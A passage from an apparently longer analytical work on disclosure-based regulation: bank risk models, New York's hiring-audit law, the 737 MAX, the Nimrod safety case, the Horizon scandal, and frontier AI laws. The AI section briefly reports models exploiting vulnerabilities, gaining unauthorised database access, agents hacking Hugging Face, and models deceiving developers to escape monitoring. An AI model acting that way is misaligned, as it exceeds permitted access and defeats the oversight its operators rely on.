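In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual loans to study the introduction of model-based regulation in Germany. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so some loans came under the new approach while others were still waiting. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups under the same economic conditions.

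An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. Loans made under the new approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans but significantly lower risk weights, so banks held less capital against loans that turned out to be riskier.

Banks charged higher interest on the loans for which their models estimated lower risk, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. Behn and colleagues also found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that random errors wouldn't produce. Honest mistakes could still explain some of the underreporting. A model fitted to good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one, and the portfolios that banks moved first may have differed from those they held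 back.

The paperwork failed to reveal risk, and it benefited large banks at the expense of smaller ones. A large bank can spread the cost of building models and getting them approved over far more loans, while a small competitor may have to keep the fixed weights and hold more capital against a similar borrower.

Supervisors can use loan defaults to check a model's predictions, much as they could use the second reading in Gujarat, but without sending anyone to take a measurement. If a model predicts a 1% default rate on 10,000 loans, the supervisor should expect about 100 defaults. If the loans are independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than 20, so 150 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. The same error is much harder to detect in a small portfolio. With 200 loans, the model predicts two defaults, but three or more would occur about a third of the time even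 if the model were accurate.

Defaults also take time to appear, and many happen together in a recession, so a bank with a bad model can plausibly blame the recession. Comparing portfolios over the same period weakens that excuse. A supervisor could also raise the capital requirement of any bank whose borrowers repeatedly default more often than it predicted, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy.

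### Hiring audits that few employers posted

Suppose the cook gives up on her benefit claim and applies to a hotel company in New York City that uses software to rank applicants. Under the city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that relies on such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

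The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 38/50, or 0.76. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

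In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the software's score. Of 26 employers that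 replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

The number of employers with covered software is therefore unknown, so the compliance rate can't be calculated. Fourteen audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used such software, but only 7% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing document is a breach. They list innocent explanations, such as notices sent by email, and less innocent ones, such as an employer paying for an audit and then hiding it.

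Some employers may have posted nothing because the law led them to avoid hiring software. One told the researchers that, to comply, it didn't use the software for jobs in New York, although it did elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the software were less biased, which no law requires employers to audit.

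The audits that employers did post were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but withholding would explain the pattern. Suppose 50 of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 30 of the good audits and one of the bad ones. About 97% of the published audits would then be good.

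Employers have a reason to do this. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The city required disclosure without protecting employers from its consequences under other laws. Such protection would weaken the threat of a lawsuit, which is one of the few reasons an employer has to fix biased software.

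The published reports were also of little use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages and often ran out of time. Auditors had left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios concerned indigenous groups. None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. If the cook found a report, she would learn how often the software selected women compared with men, but not whether it could recognise a good cook. She could ask for a person to assess her instead, but the employer wouldn't have to agree unless another law required it. If the employer refused, she could only look for work elsewhere, which is a much greater sacrifice than choosing a different restaurant.

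### What the Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

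The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had not used its formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Since both reviews covered the same companies, most of the difference seems to come from how carefully officials read the documents.

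The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review could reveal much about employers that had published nothing, where the most serious breaches would be. Accounts differ on what the department could have done about those employers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare.

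The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches nobody had complained about. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, including over algorithmic decisions.

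Better enforcement would produce more complete audits, but it wouldn't by itself show whether hiring had become fairer. Researchers could test that by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. Like Gujarat's back-checkers, they wouldn't need to announce themselves. The results would reflect the whole hiring process, including any bias people add after the software has finished.

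### Results from outside the paperwork

The studies differ most in where their evidence of results came from.

| What the law required | Result that researchers could measure | Who supplied the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution-prevention plans | Toxic releases | The factories themselves |
| Restaurant grades | Hospitalisations | Hospitals |
| Approved models of bank risk | Loan defaults | Loan records, after borrowers failed to pay |
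| Audits of hiring software | No measure of discrimination outside the audits | Nobody |

The evidence is too uneven to conclude that records work for factories and fail for banks. The most encouraging result relies on figures that the factories reported themselves, while the most damaging one comes from a case where outcomes showed that the banks' estimates were wrong. Independent measurements of the factories' releases might have made the planning laws look better or worse.

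An independent measure can still fail to show whether disclosure works. Hospitals had no stake in restaurants' grades, but outbreaks were so rare and uneven that even a large benefit could go unnoticed. Loan defaults are a better test because they are common and the bank had estimated each loan's risk in advance. Transparency laws for frontier AI developers rarely have such a measure, particularly for catastrophes, since nobody can wait for enough of them to happen to count them.

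For some of the harms they worry about, regulators can measure a random sample of results themselves. The cost would be hardest to justify in industries where results are difficult to observe, but those are also the industries for which Coglianese and Lazer recommended relying on firms' own plans. Without such a sample, a regulator could receive better plans every year and have no way to tell whether the risk had fallen.

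## Public inquiries into failures of oversight

An official inquiry can often obtain emails, drafts and test results and question the people who wrote them, whereas researchers who study a disclosure law usually see only what firms published and what happened afterwards. An inquiry can therefore establish whether overseers failed to understand a danger, never heard about it or never asked. American regulators relied on an audit of the Boeing 737 MAX, Britain's Ministry of Defence on a record of the hazards in its Nimrod aircraft, and the criminal courts on what the Post Office disclosed about its accounting system.

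### How the 737 MAX won approval

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions its nose tended to pitch up. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

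On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a falsely high reading of the plane's angle of attack. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

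The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lets some of a manufacturer's employees check the company's work on the agency's behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate in a similar way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the arrangement in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

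By November 2016, four months before the 737 MAX was certified, the FAA had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Like Gujarat's auditors, the employees who represented the FAA were paid by the company they were checking. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

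MCAS changed during this work. The first version for the MAX worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing didn't update its safety assessment, because it regarded high speed as the critical case. It had also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim each time.

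Boeing's engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because an Air Force tanker already had a system of that name. The tanker's version was much easier for pilots to overcome.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabiliser movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

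After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on which parts of a modified aircraft needed new approval. Those rules covered each change and anything the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed and MCAS didn't affect them, so they did not need new approval, even though a faulty sensor could affect MCAS.

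Boeing's own analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap, because it considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But a false reading from one sensor is much more likely than a failure of both. If each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, at least one would fail on about one flight in 50,000, and both would fail on only one in 10 billion.

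### Who knew what about MCAS

Boeing did not tell the FAA everything it knew about MCAS. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, and at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

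Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

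Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It says it repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name, called it new and explained that it had been expanded to operate at low speeds. It also says FAA staff watched the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed. But the descriptions were scattered across many documents and went to separate FAA groups. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the expansion, for example, the company asked an FAA official to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the expansion.

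The FAA also failed to follow up on what it did know. At first, its own engineers were to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the first to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. A Boeing employee had asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, but a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

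Little of this was too difficult for the FAA to understand. An engineer could easily follow how MCAS took a reading from one sensor and moved one part of the tail. It was harder to predict how pilots would cope with several alarms while the nose kept dropping, but Boeing could test that in a simulator, and its 2012 test gave a clear warning. The greater obstacle was the amount of material. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

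The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems right for MCAS, but 24 engineers could not have examined everything that 1,500 people produced. They would have had to know which system to examine, and Boeing's description of MCAS as a minor addition made that harder.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed pipe that carried hot air from the engines. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official review of the accident. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called the cause "a pure technical failure".

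The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case that should have identified the danger. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists the ways the system could cause harm, gives the estimated likelihood and severity of each, and explains what keeps the risk acceptable. An overseer can examine this argument without inspecting every part of the aircraft.

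According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included the fire risk from the hot pipe. At the handover meetings, BAE's staff gave the impression that they had finished the job. Neither the project team nor QinetiQ read the reports carefully before accepting them, and the project team later classed the fire risk as tolerable.

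The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that it "missed the key dangers". With 40% of the hazards still open, an adviser who looked up only five at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one that was open.

Nobody needed rare expertise to understand that fuel can leak and that a hot pipe can ignite it. BAE didn't tell its customer how much work remained, and the customer and its adviser didn't check. The review traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That belief relies on past results, as does London's defence of medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, but past results are weak evidence about rare accidents. Parts also wear out, so an aircraft's record in its early years is little evidence that it is safe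 when old.

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, including some on how to write safety cases. He wanted to call them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of setting out to show that an aircraft was safe. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec, lists his six principles: a case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people responsible for the aircraft should write the case, not a contractor.

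These changes address part of what went wrong. The ministry could hardly have overlooked that 40% of the hazards were open if its own staff had written a short safety case. But a short safety case can omit a hot pipe as easily as a long one can, so someone still has to compare the document with the aircraft.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from the postmaster who ran the branch, or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*, and many postmasters went to prison.

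A rule of evidence helped the prosecutors. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" (the classic wording, given in Green's *Computer says guilty*, 2023), and the rule extends to computers. Prosecutors previously had to show that a computer was working properly, but Parliament abolished that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* quotes the Commission's assurance that the new arrangement "would work fairly".

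Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to challenge the presumption. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. But postmasters saw only the figures on their branch terminals. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that Horizon made mistakes, so a postmaster needed their records to challenge the presumption. An expert briefing, *Presumption that computers are reliable*, says such a challenge is frequently "insurmountable" when a large institution runs the system.

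The courts relied on the Post Office, as prosecutor, to disclose anything that undermined its case, and it failed to do so. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In July 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Convicted postmasters did not learn of that advice until 2020. By then a group of postmasters had sued, and the High Court had found in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

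The presumption that a computer was working correctly is also a poor guide to whether a particular shortfall is real. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 sets of accounts a year, and the software gets 99.9% of them right, leaving 120 false shortfalls. If postmasters steal money in 60 other cases, software errors will account for two-thirds of all shortfalls. A judge who knows only that the computer nearly always works could easily convict an innocent postmaster.

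Horizon was a large system, and few judges could have found a bug in its code, but Fujitsu's engineers had already found several. A court that had seen the error log could have asked whether any of those faults affected the branch in question. The presumption made it easy for courts not to ask, and the Post Office's silence left the defence without the material it needed to raise the question. In Burrell's terms, the opacity came mainly from secrecy, and disclosure could have remedied much of it.

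In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for expert views on how courts should treat computer evidence. The UK Government's announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, acknowledged that the Horizon scandal had exposed the limitations of the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report that July. Afterwards, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* said the presumption was still in force and called for urgent reform. It also described a fault in the courts' own software that had made evidence disappear, or appear to. Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* puts the number of cases affected by the fault at more than 600.

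Bringing back the old requirement for every device would burden prosecutors who rely on evidence as simple as a till receipt. Parliament could instead require anyone who relies on a large system to hand over its error log and a record of who can alter the data. This would be easy where such records exist, and would give defendants something to challenge. The requirement would still depend on the honesty of whoever kept the log, so courts would need to punish omissions.

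Consequences for the people involved have been slow to come. In June 2026 a former Post Office general counsel was facing a disciplinary council (*Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, Computer Weekly, 2026). The board that advises on compensation for postmasters fears that legal regulators lack the powers to investigate the lawyers properly (Rose, *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, 2026).

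### The cases that no one investigates

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries cannot show how often the same procedures succeed. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers for many aircraft that have flown safely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that American airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years, and that worldwide there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Better pilots and air traffic control may explain much of that record, so it doesn't show that delegation is safe.

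Suppose a ministry has 1,000 safety cases, of which 300 are careless. A careless case has a 1% chance of preceding a disaster, and a careful one 0.1%. On average, 3 disasters will follow careless cases and 0.7 will follow careful ones, so inquiries will find careless paperwork about 80% of the time. The inquiries won't cover the other 297 careless cases, which were not followed by a disaster. Without data on all 1,000 cases, investigators can't calculate that careful work reduced the risk by a factor of ten.

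Investigators also know where to look. The House committee's staff collected about 600,000 pages of records after two crashes had drawn attention to MCAS. An FAA engineer in 2016 would have had to pick MCAS out from 91 certification plans without knowing where to look. An inquiry can therefore make a warning seem more obvious than it was. This excuse is weaker in the Nimrod case, where the reports openly listed the unfinished work.

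Regulators could collect some of the missing evidence by examining a random sample of files on systems that have not failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended something close to this for Boeing. It advised the FAA to look for recurring patterns in ten years of problems it had found in the company's certification work, including those it had closed.

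## Legal duties on frontier AI developers and what they have produced

Employees at Boeing and Fujitsu knew about dangers that their overseers did not. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to prevent the same problem with frontier AI. They require developers to write down how they manage the worst risks, publish some of what they write and report serious incidents. An official can enforce most of these duties without understanding how a model works, but needs some way to tell whether the documents are true.

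### What each law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Reaching that total would take about 58 days on 20,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover models the developer uses only internally. Whenever the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report.

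Other information goes only to the government. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request.

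Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A model that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of cooks would fall outside this definition.

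New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It uses SB 53's figure of 50 people and has no cost test, although some summaries still describe it as covering only risks to more than 100 people and models that cost over $100 million to train.

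New York's version is still somewhat stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident, and it needs approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this office can also write rules, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The office could therefore demand more information without new legislation, and the large developers have to cover its costs.

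Illinois went further by requiring audits. The law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

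The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most developers must keep technical documentation that regulators can request and publish a summary of the data they trained on. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights, so it is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws.

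A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but need to publish summaries only where this would help to assess or reduce the risk. They must also have independent evaluators test each such model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody qualified.

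| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Published | Framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; some safety summaries under the Code |
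| For government only | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | As in California | Incident reports and risk assessments | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model reports under the Code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the Code normally requires outside testing |
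| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would risk $1 million (0.005% of that revenue) for a first violation in any of the three states, compared with up to $600 million in the European Union. In California and New York, the penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but neither state's Act sets a penalty if they don't.

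The European Commission also has stronger powers to investigate. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and order a company to withdraw it from the market.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lawyers at the firm Davis Wright Tremaine think the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

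### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest explanation of the reasoning behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

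Three contributors to the report have since changed jobs. Two were writers: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, now at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. The third, Dean Ball, was an adviser and is now at OpenAI. Because they moved after doing the work, their new jobs are a poor reason to dismiss the report's argument. But the moves suggest that developers and regulators recruit from the same small group of experts, and officials may find it harder to challenge a company where they have former colleagues or might later want to work.

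SB 53 does much more to make companies disclose information than to help the state verify it. Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. An official can check that the report exists and that it describes an assessment. To find out whether the assessment was hard enough, she would need the test questions, the model's answers and preferably access to the model. The Act doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to any of these, and it doesn't let the office send an auditor.

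The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue over them. But a statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. To win, the attorney general would probably need evidence of what people inside the company knew.

Such evidence is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Similar rules might have helped the Boeing employees who knew about the bad simulator test of MCAS. But SB 53's protection against punishment covers only employees whose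 job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

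### A plan the company wrote itself

The obvious criticism of these laws is that they require a company to follow a framework it wrote itself. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its framework, which also gives it a reason to promise less.

One developer might promise not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon until outside experts have confirmed that the safeguards work. Another might promise to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both released the same dangerous model with the same weak safeguards, the first would have broken its framework, but the second probably wouldn't have.

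Audits don't solve this problem. In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with the law's provisions on frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says the purpose is to confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". An honest auditor could therefore give the second developer a clean report. She could recommend a stricter framework, but having a weak one wouldn't break the law.

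One defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Frontier AI also meets at least one of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for relying on firms' own plans, because regulators can't easily measure results. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework also lets a judge check whether a company did what it promised.

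Publishing a framework also makes it harder for a developer to abandon a promise quietly. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Because the 30 days start when the change is made, a developer could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework and justification on 31 March. It would have to publish a report with the model, but until then readers might still be comparing that report with the old framework.

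The criticism is correct that these laws let each developer set its own standard as low as it chooses. The laws can still be useful, because competitors, customers and legislators can compare the frameworks and see which developers have promised little. New York could also reduce the problem through its rules, for example by requiring each framework to state which test results would delay a release. Each company would still choose its own threshold, but it would be much easier to tell whether the company had crossed it.

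### What the duties have produced so far

The most visible results of these duties are the published frameworks. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. According to the Act's findings, the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, so most of them would probably have frameworks without the Act. The main change is that developers can now face a penalty for breaking them.

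An early dispute over a framework began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised rather than whether the model was safe. The Midas Project could make its case from public documents, as supporters of disclosure hope outsiders will. But only the attorney general can bring a case for civil penalties, so a watchdog that believes a company has broken its framework can do little more than complain.

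The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so there has been no enforcement under them. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported in California. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. New York's equivalent begins a year later.

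Even then, the totals will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that models are safe, that companies fail to report incidents, or that few events meet the definition. SB 53 counts theft of model weights or loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, people outside both companies had good reason to want an investigation. A similar attack that hurt nobody and did limited damage would probably qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

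This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. Regulators could learn a lot about how attacks happen from the smaller incidents. But if one attack in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, a state that receives reports only of catastrophes will not learn about the other 999.

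*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. It scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. The indicators covered how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release.

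The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the 18-point fall doesn't mean that the same companies disclosed that much less. If ten companies averaged 58 and three newcomers scored 14 each, the average would drop to about 48 even if the original ten disclosed as much as before. The 2025 index also came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can be a baseline for that law but not a test of it.

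A high score also shows only that a company has disclosed a lot, so a developer could earn points by thoroughly describing a dangerous model. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifically requires some of the most useful disclosures, such as how well a monitor can follow a model's chain of thought.

### Who would choose the auditors

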